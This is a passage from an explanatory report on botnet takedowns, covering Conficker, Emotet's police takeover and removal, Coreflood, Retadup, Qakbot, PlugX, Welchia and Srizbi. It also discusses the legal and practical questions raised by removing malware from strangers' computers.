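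About a week later the author used the other channel to distribute a new version, Conficker E, which passed from one C machine to another without domain names. *Conficker Worm Targets Microsoft Windows Systems*, an alert from the US government's computer emergency team (US-CERT), reports that E also resumed the search for unpatched computers. E installed Waledac, which sends spam, and SpyProtect 2009, a fake antivirus program that asks for money. On 3 May E deleted itself and left C behind.

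Waledac was somebody else's malware, so the working group's members inferred that Conficker's author had given another criminal group access to his machines. The fixed end date made it look like a rental, but nobody could establish whether he was paid. The defenders had organised more than a hundred registries to block the domain names Conficker could use for updates, and the author delivered his only known payload through its peer-to-peer network instead.

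### Spreading without a commander

Most infected machines still ran A or B, which kept scanning for new victims whether or not they could reach their author. In May 2009 Symantec estimated the rate at 50,000 computers a day, which The Register's *Conficker* (2009) reported as new infections. SC Magazine (2009), which interviewed Dean Turner of Symantec, said the worm was attempting to infect about 50,000 new PCs a day, and the Rendon Group noted that some of the machines had been infected before.

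If the worm had infected 50,000 new machines a day, it would have added 7.5 million between late May and late October. Shadowserver estimated a total of about seven million in October, including the millions infected before May. Most of the daily figure must therefore have been failed attempts and reinfections, or new infections that roughly replaced the machines people cleaned or threw away. The botnet was staying about the same size.

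Conficker C could not spread by itself, and E was gone after 3 May, so the scanning in late May came from machines infected with A, B and B++, which the working group had cut off most thoroughly. The worm could still spread by its original methods without an order from anyone. Some companies removed it from their networks and then let it back in on an employee's USB stick.

The peer-to-peer network was also still in use. According to eWeek's *Why the Conficker Worm Is Still Plaguing Windows Users*, IBM's X-Force research team found in May that the number of addresses using the network had stayed about the same since April. The network shrank considerably later in the year.

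### Nobody knew when to stop

The group could not safely stop blocking names while millions of machines carried A or B. In a conference call in late February, members first asked how long the blocking should go on, but they never settled the question. Nearly all the country registries agreed, with varying enthusiasm, to continue until the end of 2009. Some later announced that they would stop blocking C's names. The registries for A's and B's names, which the group regarded as more important, stayed in the effort.

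By 2010 the group had blocked several million names. ICANN had waived its fees, but this did not pay for the registries' work. Their staff had to block names, investigate collisions and withhold names that the registries might otherwise have sold. Piscitello concluded that the method does not scale. The author could lengthen his list by changing a few numbers in his code, while the defenders then needed more organisations and staff time, and had more chances to make a mistake.

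The uncertainty about the end date also affected the group's decisions. One member told the Rendon Group that some work on the worm's encryption would have taken at least six months, and that the group never began it because nobody expected the effort to last that long. Another thought that Zeus, a family of malware used to steal bank log-ins, had grown so large partly because "we were all working on Conficker". Others doubted that the same people could have handled two such worms at once. Several recommended paying a handful of staff to do the daily checking, although some of them thought the mistakes made in March might have happened anyway.

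ICANN's one lasting change was a formal procedure, set up with the registries of generic endings such as .com, that lets a registry facing a serious threat ask to be excused from particular terms of its contract. One security expert, whom Piscitello quotes anonymously, warned that the community had received some leeway because this was the first time, and that a single mistake next time would draw much more criticism.

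### Did the blocking work, or did the author hold back?

The working group saw keeping the author from taking control of the botnet as its greatest success. All but one of the people who discussed this with the Rendon Group called the effort a success or a qualified success. The introduction to the Rendon Group's history credits the working group with preventing serious damage, but a later passage says that the author "did not seem to have tried his or her hardest" and suggests that publicity may have scared the author off. Joffe, who chaired the working group, has stressed that the history was the Rendon Group's independent work and does not necessarily reflect the members' views.

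The author's behaviour up to April 2009 supports the members' view. He released B++ within days of the announcement, then rewrote most of the worm to use two hundred times as many domain names and to add a channel that needed none. He probably would not have done this work if the blocking had not hindered him. He also followed his opponents closely. When cryptographers repaired a fault in an algorithm that B used, he put the same repair into C within weeks.

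From April the author had a working peer-to-peer network of up to about a million machines, which the registries could not interfere with. He used it for a month to send spam and sell fake antivirus software, and then, as far as anyone knows, never again. Blocking domains cannot explain why he stopped. The attention and Microsoft's reward may have frightened him, or he may have been waiting for a better customer.

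Petty fraud may have been the plan from the beginning. The first version of the worm tried to download fake antivirus software in November 2008, months before anyone organised against it, and the last version delivered fake antivirus software in April 2009. Skilled programmers do commit ordinary crimes, so the worm's quality is weak evidence of its purpose, though some analysts found fraud too mundane a use for such a well-made worm.

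The group's claim is strongest for the several million machines that stayed on versions A and B. They had no peer-to-peer channel, so the author's easiest way to reach them was through the daily domain names, and the defenders know of no name that he captured after March 2009. However, Porras and his colleagues found that every version of the worm closed the Windows flaw to other malware but left it open to other Conficker machines, and they counted this among the worm's ways of receiving updates. If the author controlled the C machines, he might have been able to use them to push signed code into the older ones.

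Several members admitted that their defence needed to be nearly perfect, and that a truly determined author would have found a gap. In March he had found at least two gaps within two weeks. By mid-2010 he had made no known attempt to update the worm since Conficker E, so nobody had seen how well the blocking would hold against repeated attempts.

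## How did police use Emotet's own servers to remove it?

The police forces that took over Emotet in January 2021 got inside the servers where its bots collected updates. They left their own file there, and it switched Emotet off three months later. The defenders against Conficker could not do the same, because they held the domain names but could not get the worm to run their code.

### What Emotet was by 2020

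Emotet first appeared in 2014 as a program for stealing bank log-ins. By 2020 its operators mainly sold access to infected computers, charging other criminals to install their own malware. TrickBot, which steals banking details, and the ransomware Ryuk both spread this way. Sophos, a security company, had listed seven families of password-stealing malware and three of ransomware that routinely followed an Emotet infection. German police estimated that Emotet and the malware it brought in had caused at least 14.5 million euros of damage in Germany, according to BornCity's *German BKA initiate a takedown of Emotet malware infrastructure* (2021).

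The emails posed as invoices, shipping notices or information about COVID-19. Some continued real exchanges that Emotet had stolen from infected mailboxes, under a faked sender's address. nic.at's *CERT.at provides support after Emotet takedown* (2021) gives this as one reason for Emotet's success. The attached or linked Word document asked the reader to "enable macros", which let a small program inside the document install the malware. The operators also changed the code constantly to get past antivirus programs that look for known malware. The Dutch IT magazine Computable cites a count of about 200 new versions a day in 2019, up from 70 in 2018.

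Emotet consisted of three separate botnets, which researchers called epochs. Each had its own victims, servers and encryption keys, and a bot in one could not communicate with the others. Capturing a single epoch would have left the other two running.

### How far it spread by itself

Emotet's operators had to run an email campaign to reach a new organisation, and someone there had to open a document from it. After infecting a few machines on a network, Emotet could spread to others as a worm, without another email. Eurojust and Europol said this made it one of the most resilient pieces of malware in circulation, but they gave no figure for how many infections happened this way.

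Emotet therefore depended on its operators much more than Conficker, which kept scanning for victims after it was cut off. Without its servers, Emotet could not send new email campaigns. It could at most spread within networks it had already entered or infect people who opened old emails.

### Getting inside the servers

The German investigation began when the federal criminal police (BKA) learned of a server in Brazil that was distributing malware and whose logs had been left open for anyone to read, according to *Gefangen im Netz?* (Bertram, 2022), a talk by one of the Frankfurt prosecutors on the case. The logs pointed to a machine in Germany. The prosecutors had it monitored, but it turned out to be a dead end. The BKA's analysis of the malware gave better leads, and wiretaps on many other servers followed.

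The Dutch police opened their own case in July 2019, after a warning from the United States. They worked with Cryptolaemus, a group of security specialists who tracked Emotet and published what they found. The specialists signed confidentiality agreements. The police told them what they saw in the traffic between servers, and the specialists explained new versions of the malware and how the botnet worked. By April 2020 the investigators had a good map of the system, including its division into epochs.

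DW's *Investigators shut down 'world's most dangerous' malware* (2021) called the operation a two-year investigation in eight countries. The two-year figure is approximate. By the time of the takeover, the German case had been open for almost two and a half years, since August 2018, and the Dutch one for about eighteen months.

While watching Emotet, the police could sometimes see that it had got into a company's network some time before anyone installed ransomware there. Waiting would have taught them more about the criminals' methods, but the Dutch team chose to warn companies as quickly as possible, through covert channels that kept the investigation secret.

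Until September 2020 the Dutch police could only listen in on Emotet. Then its operators moved two of their three main servers from Russia to the Netherlands. A Dutch law in force since 2019 allows police, under strict conditions, to secretly break into computers on Dutch territory when they investigate serious crimes. Officers broke into the servers at night, when the operators were less active. They could then watch the operators start new campaigns, see how bots stole passwords, and identify the servers that kept the system running.

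Police action had not brought those servers within reach. If the servers had stayed in Russia, investigators would have had to ask for help through official channels, and according to Computable, such requests often take a long time and may go unanswered. Hundreds of relays hid Emotet's main servers and protected them from blocking, but every relay led back to those few machines, so whoever controlled them could reach the bots through the operators' own channels.

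### The takeover on 26 January 2021

Because Emotet used numerical addresses that kept changing, investigators had no registry to ask for help, unlike in the Conficker case. Bertram and her colleagues obtained what she called a "hybrid" court order. It combined the seizure of servers with technical measures to redirect traffic, and covered systems that the investigators had not yet discovered.

The police had found backups on some of the servers, and the Dutch authorities feared that the operators could use such copies to restart quickly. According to the statement reproduced by Privacy-Web, police therefore had to act in all the countries at the same time. On 26 January German officers seized seventeen servers, and police in the Netherlands, Lithuania and Ukraine seized others at Germany's request. In Ukraine, officers also took control of the infrastructure from one of the suspected operators.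 Britain's National Crime Agency counted about 700 command servers taken offline (WeLiveSecurity, 2021).

The Dutch team locked the operators out and left a new update file on the servers. The bots were programmed to look for updates, so they downloaded it themselves. The FBI's affidavit credits a single foreign partner with replacing the file. Press reports identified that partner as the BKA, but the Dutch said the file was on Dutch servers. The BKA and the Dutch had built the replacement servers together, so both accounts may be right.

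Hasherezade and Segura (2021), of the security company Malwarebytes, analyzed the file. When run, the file first checked the date. Before 25 April, it unpacked a component that looked very much like ordinary Emotet. On a computer without Emotet, this component copied itself into a folder under a random name and set itself to start with Windows. It then contacted a command server, as Emotet always had, but the server now belonged to the police.

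For three months, these computers kept running a form of Emotet that the criminals could no longer reach. The researchers also infected a test machine by opening one of the old malicious documents, and the machine downloaded the police file. Victims who opened a leftover Emotet email after the takeover could therefore get the police version. The Dutch announcement that the infection was "no longer active" on more than a million computers was premature, because the code was still running and machines that were switched off had not yet fetched the update.

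Germany's BKA sent the recorded IP addresses of infected computers to the federal information security office, which told the affected network operators and asked them to warn their customers. Other countries' computer emergency teams received the addresses of their own victims. The FBI told more than twenty American hosting companies that criminals were using machines on their networks, and its attachés passed hundreds of addresses to authorities in more than fifty countries. The Dutch police set up a website where people could check whether their email address was among 600,000 that investigators had found alongside stolen passwords.

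### Counting the victims

The official figures differ by a factor of more than thirty, mostly because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 1.6 million | Computers, identified by IP address, that appeared infected between 1 April 2020 and 17 January 2021 | Justice Department |
| Over 45,000 | The part of that total located in the United States | Justice Department |
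| Over 1 million | Infected systems worldwide known to the Dutch investigation | Privacy-Web |
| Over 50,000 | Systems redirected to the police's evidence servers | Bertram |

The Justice Department based its count of 1.6 million infected computers on addresses from Emotet servers that foreign police had entered. The count is a running total over nine and a half months, so it has the same weaknesses as the Torpig and PlugX address counts. It also includes machines that their owners had cleaned or thrown away before the takeover. In the same announcement, a senior official said Emotet had infected "hundreds of thousands" of computers in the United States. The department's US count of 45,000 covers only the last months, while he may have meant the whole period since 2014.

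Bertram's 50,000 is the only figure here for machines under police control. She did not say what period it covered, or whether it included every country or only the systems in the German case. If it covers every country, the live botnet was far smaller than the headlines suggested. CPO Magazine's *Emotet Malware Taken Down By Global Law Enforcement Effort* reported that police had pushed the clean-up to 1.6 million devices, but that number comes from the addresses logged before the takeover and does not measure how many machines downloaded the file. The same caution applies to the "roughly one million computers" in SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation*.

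### The removal on 25 April 2021

The removal was set for 25 April. Researchers who first read the code announced it for 25 March because the program counted months from zero, which made April month three. SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* gives the time as 1 p.m. on each computer's clock. If a machine was off then, the removal routine would run the next time the file started.

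The routine ended Emotet's processes and deleted the registry entries and Windows services that relaunched it each time the computer restarted. Press reports called this uninstalling, but Bertram said more precisely that the operators' program file stayed on the computer in quarantine, where it could no longer run. On 16 April the BKA had published a search pattern that administrators could use to find what remained.

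The police file also left other criminals' malware in place, as the FBI's Newman had told the court it would. Duo, another security company, quoted a warning that named TrickBot, QakBot and IcedID. The file could do nothing about passwords the criminals had already stolen. A company that relied only on the police clean-up could still face a ransomware attack through the malware that Emotet had let in.

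The police probably waited so that administrators would have time to check their machines for other infections, as Hasherezade and Segura suggested. If Emotet had vanished in January, many owners would never have known to look for TrickBot. The police also collected addresses from the bots' calls and passed them on to network operators. But the delay helped only people who received a warning and acted on it. On everyone else's machines, whatever Emotet had installed went undisturbed for another 89 days.

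### Who allowed police to change the victims' computers?

Under section 303a of the German Criminal Code, anyone who unlawfully deletes or alters another person's data commits an offence, so the police needed a legal basis. To justify the operation, the authorities relied heavily on where they had acted. According to the Justice Department, foreign officers replaced a file on servers in their own territory, and the infected computers then downloaded it. Hasherezade and Segura noted the affidavit's explicit statement that FBI agents had not replaced the file. The department added that the operation affected only what the Emotet operators had installed, not the computer owners' own information.

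A weakness of this argument is that the file acted on the victims' computers, most of them outside the countries that ran the operation's servers, and nobody had asked the owners for permission. Bertram described the prosecutors' long work drafting requests for legal assistance with colleagues in the Netherlands, Ukraine and Lithuania, where servers were located. Countries with only victims received lists of infected addresses.

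German critics argued that the BKA had probably exceeded its powers, even if the result was welcome, and called for a legal review. Germany's constitutional court had recognised a right to the integrity of one's own computer systems in 2008. Bertram cited seizure orders and *Annexkompetenz*, an implied power to take the steps that an explicit power requires. The police servers were officially meant to preserve evidence. Redirecting bots to them fits that purpose fairly well, but switching off the malware on a stranger's computer fits it badly, because doing so prevents crime and collects no evidence.

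The practical case for removal is easier to make. In *Maßnahmen aktiver Cyberabwehr*, a German legal study of what security researchers may do, Boll, Gärtner and colleagues (2024) called removal indispensable because operators might build new infrastructure and regain control of bots that defenders had only cut off. This explains why police would want the power to remove malware, but it does not establish that the BKA had it. A later bill in the Bundestag, the German parliament, would give the federal police forces explicit authority to redirect traffic and to read, delete and alter data on computers in order to avert threats. The bill describes these powers as new, which gives the critics some support.

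An expert cited by ImmuniWeb warned that a removal could damage a computer with an unusual configuration. The expert also feared that hostile states would follow the example and run "cleaning" operations of their own, and that investigators would then find it almost impossible to tell a clean-up from an attack.

### What the police could do, and when

| Date | Observability | Interruptibility | Steerability | Attributability |
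|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Good view of the servers, through wiretaps and captured malware | Only by warning individual victims | None | Little |
| From September 2020 | View from inside two of the three main servers | Within reach, but unused | Within reach, but unused | Police could watch the operators at work |
| 26 January 2021 | Bots called police servers | Operators locked out | Bots ran the police file | One suspect's premises searched in Ukraine; no arrests |
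| 25 April 2021 | Ended as the bots stopped calling | Emotet stopped wherever the file had arrived | Ended with the bots | No direct change |

The judgement that this was within reach is based on what the Dutch team did in January, when it used its access to the servers to lock the operators out and replace the update. Acting in September would have alerted the operators before police controlled their third main server and their backups.

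The police changed which servers the bots contacted and set a date for the bots to stop, but did not use them for anything else. Once the bots stopped, the police could no longer see or control the infected machines through Emotet, so they could not use it to find computers that still had TrickBot in May.

Investigators came away from the Ukrainian searches with a suspect, two witnesses to question and a large amount of data, but they were still looking for Emotet's leader years after the takedown.

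### Emotet's return

Emotet came back in November 2021, less than ten months after the takeover. Computers infected with TrickBot began installing a new version of Emotet, and the new bots were soon sending spam. Emotet had once spread TrickBot in the same way.

The old botnet did not revive, and the risk that Boll and colleagues describe did not materialise, because the April removal had left almost nothing running for the operators to reclaim. They had to find new machines, which they got through TrickBot. Some of these machines may have caught TrickBot from the original Emotet. If so, malware that police left in place helped rebuild the botnet they had removed, though the number of such machines is unknown.

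The rebuilt Emotet ran as two new botnets with new servers and new keys, so the access police had gained in 2020 did not work against it. Outsiders could again watch it through captured samples and honeypots, but they could not stop it or send it a file. The police still had the evidence from the first operation, and of the four abilities, their knowledge of the people involved survived best.

Emotet sent large amounts of spam in the first half of 2022, fell silent that summer, returned in November and paused again until March 2023. By then Microsoft had begun to block macros in documents from the internet, which had been the operators' usual way in, so they tried other kinds of attachment, including OneNote files. The last well-documented campaigns date from the spring of 2023. It is uncertain whether the operators have given up, since Emotet had gone quiet for months at a time before.

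## When can defenders give orders to someone else's botnet?

A bot carries out any order that passes the checks its author wrote into it. Some malware checks almost nothing, so a defender who takes over its server can start giving orders at once. Other malware verifies that each order comes from the author, so a defender can control every domain name and server the bots contact and still be unable to command them. Emotet's bots ran the police file because it reached them through the operators' own servers. Defenders held nearly all of Conficker's domain names for months but could not make any infected machine remove the worm.

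### How Conficker checked its orders

Conficker checked updates using digital signatures, which depend on a pair of matching keys. The author keeps one key private and builds the other, the public key, into every copy of the malware. Before releasing an update, he runs the file through a hash function, which condenses it into a short number that changes if anyone alters the file. He transforms that number with the private key and attaches the result to the file. A bot reverses the transformation with the public key, computes the file's hash, and runs the file only if the two numbers match.

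An example with small numbers shows why this stops a defender. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. If an update has the hash 4, the author raises 4 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. A bot raises 16 to the third power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the file's hash. If a defender swaps in a removal tool whose hash is 5 but keeps the old signature, the bot still gets 4 from the signature. That doesn't match the tool's hash, so the bot discards the tool.

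To sign the tool properly, the defender needs the 7, and the practical way to find it is to split 33 into 3 times 11. That is easy for 33, but nobody knows how to split a well-chosen number hundreds of digits long in a reasonable time. Conficker A used a 309-digit number, which already made the key very hard to break, and the later versions used a 1,234-digit number.

Leder and Werner (2009), in *Know Your Enemy*, a paper for the volunteer research group the Honeynet Project, looked for a way around Conficker's signature check. They considered breaking the key, and also building a different program with the same hash as a genuine update, so that the update's signature would be valid for it. They found building such a program virtually impossible, and nobody had yet seen a signed update for Conficker A whose signature they could copy. Machines infected with Conficker B accepted updates from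 other infected computers, so they also considered sending those machines a fake Conficker attack that pointed to a cleaning program. But B applied the same signature check to those files.

Piscitello wrote that "presumably" only the author had the private key, and nobody has shown otherwise. Defenders therefore could not send an order using the names alone.

However, a signature check may not stop someone who can exploit other flaws in the program. The original version of Leder and Werner's paper explained such flaws in Conficker, but they removed that section from the public version at the Conficker Working Group's request. They did not give the group's reasons, but publication would have helped criminals to take over millions of computers and the worm's author to repair his code. Several people who spoke to The Rendon Group also worried that another organisation or a government might hijack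 the botnet, and described how it could be done with considerable effort. Defenders may therefore have been technically able to take command, but they would have had to break into the worm on strangers' computers, which is legally much riskier than registering a domain name.

### Tools that needed an owner's help

Leder and Werner turned instead to tools that administrators could run on machines they controlled. These tools exploited behaviors that Conficker's author could not easily remove.

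After infecting a computer, Conficker filtered requests to the faulty Windows function to stop other attackers from using the same flaw. The filter always rejected suspicious requests with error code 87, where a clean copy of Windows would have given a different answer. An administrator could therefore find the infected machines on a network by sending each machine a harmless request and checking the reply. Conficker installed its filter even on computers that had Microsoft's patch, so the scan also found those that had caught the worm from a USB stick.

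Another tool searched a computer's memory for the worm author's public key. Every copy of a given version needed the same key to check the same update, and such a long string of random-looking bytes was unlikely to appear in any other program. When the tool found the key, it overwrote the worm's code with instructions that stopped the worm but left the surrounding Windows process running. The effect lasted only until the next restart.

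Some organisations found that machines they had cleaned were infected again as soon as they restarted, so Leder and Werner wrote them a vaccine called Nonficker. Conficker allowed only one copy of itself to run at a time. It set a named marker in Windows when it ran, and a new copy that found the marker shut itself down. Nonficker set the markers for all three versions before the worm could start. Conficker's author could have defeated it by changing the marker names in a new version, but existing copies would have remained blocked.

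The two researchers also published attack patterns that network monitors could look for, a program that listed the daily domain names, and a way to predict the apparently random file names of B and C from the computer's name. These gave administrators a quick and easy way to find and clean infected machines, but owners who did not know their machines were infected had no reason to download any of it. The working group regarded clean-up as its biggest failure.

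### Coreflood, 2011

Coreflood recorded keystrokes and private communications, which its operators used to steal money from bank accounts. It had run for nearly a decade and infected more than two million computers when the US government moved against it, according to the Department of Justice. On 12 April 2011 the government seized five command servers and 29 domain names. Seizing the servers alone would not have protected the victims, because Coreflood kept collecting passwords when no server answered. The government therefore obtained permission from a federal court in Connecticut to respond to the bots itself and command them to stop.

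Coreflood was an old botnet that, unlike many newer ones, did not check who was sending its commands, according to Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011). The Internet Systems Consortium, a non-profit that maintains basic internet software, set up the replacement servers. A researcher who helped with the case told Dark Reading, in *Coreflood Botnet An Attractive Target For Takedown For Many Reasons*, that their software "sends nothing but the 'stop' command".

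The stop command worked only until someone restarted the computer. Coreflood then started again, and the server had to send the command again. The court's permission also covered only computers in the United States, so the servers recorded connections from computers abroad but didn't send them the command.

This difference allows a rough test of what the order achieved. The US government's *Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011) counted calls per day from infected computers and compared each day with 13 April. By 22 April the calls had fallen by nearly 90 per cent in the United States and by more than 75 per cent elsewhere, so they fell nearly as much where nobody had sent the stop command. The government said that Coreflood's operators had kept changing the program to stay ahead of antivirus software, and that the antivirus companies caught up once the operators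 could no longer change it. Owners who received a warning may also have disconnected their machines, and the FBI had reached more owners in the United States than abroad. The figures may slightly overstate the operation's effect, since 22 April was Good Friday and some office computers would have been off.

The stop command helped the victims more than it improved the statistics. One hospital network found Coreflood on about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers. Because the program was no longer running, the staff could investigate and repair the damage without first having to stop further data loss.

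The government chose not to receive the contents of the bots' messages, so it could not tell one infected machine from another. It told the court that it did not know how many machines were infected. It could give the bots an order, but it learned less about them than the Torpig researchers, who sent no orders and collected everything the bots sent.

The FBI permanently removed Coreflood only from the computers of victims who had signed a consent form. It used a command built into Coreflood that made the software uninstall itself. FBI agent Briana Neumiller stated in the *Declaration of Briana Neumiller* (2011) that the bureau had tested the command on its own infected machines and that it did not affect users' files. By June the FBI had issued about 19,000 uninstall commands to computers belonging to 24 organisations, none of which reported any harm, according to the security news site Krebs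 on Security (2011).

The FBI then asked to switch off its server, which needed constant monitoring, because the botnet had stopped shrinking. The FBI acknowledged that Coreflood would start running again on the remaining machines, although the operators would still be unable to reach them through the seized domain names.

### Retadup, Qakbot and PlugX

Later operations went further than Coreflood's temporary stop, and removed malware from computers whose owners had not been asked.

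Retadup was a worm that mostly infected Windows computers in Latin America and used them to generate cryptocurrency. Researchers at the antivirus company Avast found a flaw in the way its bots communicated with their server. A specially crafted reply from the server would make the malware destroy itself without running any new code on the victim's computer. Much of the server infrastructure was in France, so Avast reported the flaw to the cybercrime unit of the French gendarmerie, which obtained a prosecutor's approval. On 2 July 2019 the gendarmes replaced the criminals' server with one that sent this reply.

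Qakbot, which spread by email and was used to deliver ransomware, was better protected. Its operators encrypted their traffic and hid their servers behind infected computers that acted as relays. But the FBI had gained access to their infrastructure, and in August 2023 it made the relays install a replacement component with a new encryption key, which locked the operators out. The FBI then routed the bots to its own servers, which told them to download an uninstaller that law enforcement had written. As with Emotet, encryption did not protect the operators once investigators had access to the system that held the keys.

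The PlugX worm took orders from whoever controlled its one fixed address, which the French company Sekoia had acquired for its sinkhole. This variant had a built-in command to delete itself. French investigators and Sekoia showed the FBI how to use it, and the FBI obtained the first of nine warrants in August 2024 and announced the operation in January 2025. The command removed PlugX's files and startup settings, then the program itself.

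| Botnet | When | Why the bots obeyed | What the order did | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coreflood | April to June 2011 | No check on who sent a command | Stopped the program until restart; uninstalled it with consent | Stop command: US computers only. Uninstall: about 19,000 commands to 24 organisations |
| Retadup | From July 2019 | Flaw in the protocol | Made the worm destroy itself | Over 850,000 infections worldwide, by Avast's count |
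| Qakbot | August 2023 | FBI access to the operators' system | Installed an uninstaller | About 700,000 infected computers identified, over 200,000 of them in the US |
| PlugX | August 2024 to January 2025 | Control of one address and a built-in delete command | Deleted the worm | About 4,258 US computers and networks |

The figures in the last column are not directly comparable. The Qakbot total is the number of computers that investigators had identified as infected, not the number known to have run the uninstaller.

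Defenders chose the order in each case, but the malware limited their options. Retadup's flaw allowed only self-destruction, and PlugX and Coreflood already contained removal commands. The Qakbot and Emotet files were new code, which gave police more freedom but also more responsibility if the code failed. In all of these operations, defenders used their control only to stop the software, and after that they could no longer command the machines.

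### Removing malware without asking

One argument for removal is that most owners do not know their computers are infected. The Coreflood memorandum called the malware a program that they "never intended to have running". Consent forms worked for 24 organisations, but the FBI told the court that it could not notify every owner, partly because it could not identify them all or find accurate contact details. Avast reported that over 85 per cent of Retadup's victims had no antivirus software beyond what came with Windows. These users are unlikely to see a notice on a police website or act on it.

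Infected machines also harm other people through spam, stolen data and attacks on third parties, so those people have an interest in the decision as well as the owner. An operator who is only cut off may regain control, as Boll and colleagues argued. Gunter Ollmann, a security researcher quoted in Dark Reading's *Feds Ready To Take Next Step Of Uninstalling Coreflood Malware*, acknowledged that the debate would go on but thought forcing the uninstall command would do more good than harm.

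Chris Palmer, technology director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected even to the milder stop command. In Wired's April 2011 coverage he called it "an extremely sketchy action to take". He worried that nobody can know what a command will do on every stranger's computer, any of which might control hospital equipment or a production line. The Torpig researchers had declined to send their bots even an empty configuration file for the same reason. The Department of Justice acknowledged in *Coordinated Law Enforcement Action Leads to Massive Reduction in Size* that the Coreflood victims included hospitals, airports and a police department. Their computers had been receiving the stop command before the FBI told them about it.

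Testing reduces this risk, and so does using a command already built into the malware, since its developers had a reason to make it work. It is reassuring that no well-known removal has broken an important machine so far. But the 24 organisations that reported no harm are a small sample, and they had agreed in advance and knew what to look for. An owner who had never heard of the operation would be unlikely to connect a fault with it. Leaving the malware in place is also risky, and on a hospital's computers it could lead to ransomware. The two risks are closer to equal for a keylogger that has been cut off from its operators but not removed.

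Jurisdiction is harder to settle by testing. Bots call their server from wherever they are, so a server that answers every call changes computers all over the world. The US government restricted Coreflood's stop command to American addresses and passed the foreign ones to the authorities in each country. In the Retadup case, a French prosecutor approved an order that took effect mainly in Latin America. Both choices had drawbacks. The American restriction left foreign victims with a running keylogger, and the French operation cleaned hundreds of thousands of computers without giving much say to the governments of the countries where those computers were.

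Sekoia proposed a compromise for PlugX that it called "sovereign disinfection". It had the means to delete the worm everywhere but let each country's authorities decide whether to request a clean-up of the addresses in their own country. This gives the order some democratic backing, but it is slow and leaves infections in countries that never reply. It also depends on databases that match addresses to countries, which can be wrong when a machine uses a VPN. A government's agreement also doesn't mean that the machines' owners have consented.

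In the United States, the main safeguard was a judge. The Coreflood injunction formally ordered the thirteen unnamed defendants to stop committing fraud, and the FBI enforced it by sending their software a command to stop running. The defendants never appeared, so the government argued that the court could rely on the government's sworn statements alone. The owners of the infected computers were not parties to the case. The Department of Justice promised that owners it identified could opt out "if for some reason they want to keep Coreflood running", but owners who didn't know about the infection could not do so.

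The judge could still restrict the servers to one command and one country, set an end date and require reports, and these limits constrained the FBI. But the judge could not easily check the code or hear from an opposing expert.

Critics also feared that one such order would lead to others, and Coreflood did become the model for later cases. When the Department of Justice sought to use substitute servers against the banking malware Dridex in 2015, it cited Coreflood and the 2014 operation against GameOver Zeus as precedents for using the same legal powers. In a memorandum on Kelihos, a spam botnet, the department cited all three cases. It also asked for a search warrant "in an abundance of caution" in case a court regarded the technical measures as a search or seizure of a victim's computer. The FBI used almost the same words for Emotet in 2021.

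Over the same period the orders went further. In 2011 the FBI stopped a program temporarily and removed it only with written consent. By 2024 it was deleting PlugX first and asking internet providers to inform the owners afterwards. The warrants brought each operation before a judge, and the public could read about them once the courts unsealed them. But after Emotet, one expert had feared that hostile states would run "clean-ups" of their own, and such states could now cite several years of precedent.

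Operators can also fight back. Avast feared that Retadup's authors would notice the preparations and push ransomware to their victims, so it kept the work quiet until the servers had changed hands. In September 2024 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had disabled malware on a botnet of more than 200,000 devices run by a Chinese company. During that operation, someone tried and failed to overwhelm the FBI's servers with traffic. Malware can also interfere with removal. Conficker C looked for security tools once a second and shut them down, which is why Leder and Werner advised disabling it as quickly as possible. Defenders therefore usually work secretly and quickly, which leaves less time to test and to tell owners.

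### Why not send a worm after a worm?

An order sent through a command server reaches only the machines that contact it. A repair worm would instead look for vulnerable computers, break in through the same flaw as the malware, remove it and install the patch. Techdirt's *FBI Hijacks Botnet, With Court Order* (2011) noted that people had discussed such "good samaritan" programs for years and many experts had warned of large and dangerous side effects.

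In August 2003, about a week after the Blaster worm began spreading through a flaw in Windows, an unknown author released a second worm, Welchia, also called Nachi. Welchia entered a computer through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, tried to download Microsoft's patch and restarted the machine. Its author had programmed it to delete itself in 2004.

Welchia removed Blaster from many machines, but it searched for new machines so heavily that its traffic clogged the networks it was supposed to help. It disrupted Air Canada's check-in systems and the internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps. Administrators had to clean up Welchia as well as Blaster, and some had no chance to test the patch before Welchia installed it.

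A repair worm has faults that a command server does not. If something went wrong, the FBI could switch off its Coreflood server, and the bots would receive no further orders. Nobody could recall the repair worm Welchia. It also entered computers that Blaster had never infected, causing problems for their owners, and used those computers to attack others. Adding a way to control the copies would turn a repair worm into a botnet that criminals could try to hijack.

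A repair worm that relied on the usual attack through the Windows flaw would also have worked badly against Conficker. Conficker's filter blocked that attack, so the worm would have got into unpatched computers that were clean but failed to enter most of the infected ones.

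## How long does a takedown last, and what does it leave behind?

Most takedowns cut bots off from their operators without removing the malware, so the infected machines keep trying to contact a server. The takedown lasts until the operators regain contact with the machines or the owners clean them.

### Srizbi's two weeks

In November 2008 researchers estimated that one botnet, Srizbi, sent 40 per cent of the world's spam. Its command servers were at McColo, a hosting company that other firms had accused of sheltering criminals. On 11 November the two companies that connected McColo to the internet cut it off, and spam volumes fell by about two-thirds. A week later FireEye (2008) had identified more than 450,000 IP addresses that were still trying to reach Srizbi's missing servers.

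Srizbi bots that could not reach McColo computed new domain names on a three-day cycle and tried those instead. FireEye worked out the algorithm and began buying the names before the operators could. Its chief security content officer, Fengmin Gong, told Keizer (2008), in *Massive botnet returns from the dead, starts spamming*, that the company had bought a couple of hundred names when it decided it could not afford to continue. Those names would have cost no more than about $2,000 at the five to ten dollars each that the Torpig researchers paid two months later, but FireEye was paying alone and would have had to keep buying names indefinitely.

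The operators registered the next five names and pointed them at servers in Estonia. Late on 25 November, two weeks after McColo went offline, the bots began to reconnect. They received a new version of the malware with the Estonian servers written into it, and then an order to send spam to Russian speakers, probably as a test.

The Register's *Srizbi spam botnet in failed resurrection* (2008) reports that the botnet's attempted return lasted about 13 hours, until its control servers in Estonia lost their connection. Some 100,000 infected machines could have connected in that time, though many were probably switched off. Computerwoche's *Estonian ISP cuts off control servers for Srizbi botnet* identifies the host as Starline Web Services, a very small provider. One server in Frankfurt was still running when The Register published its story.

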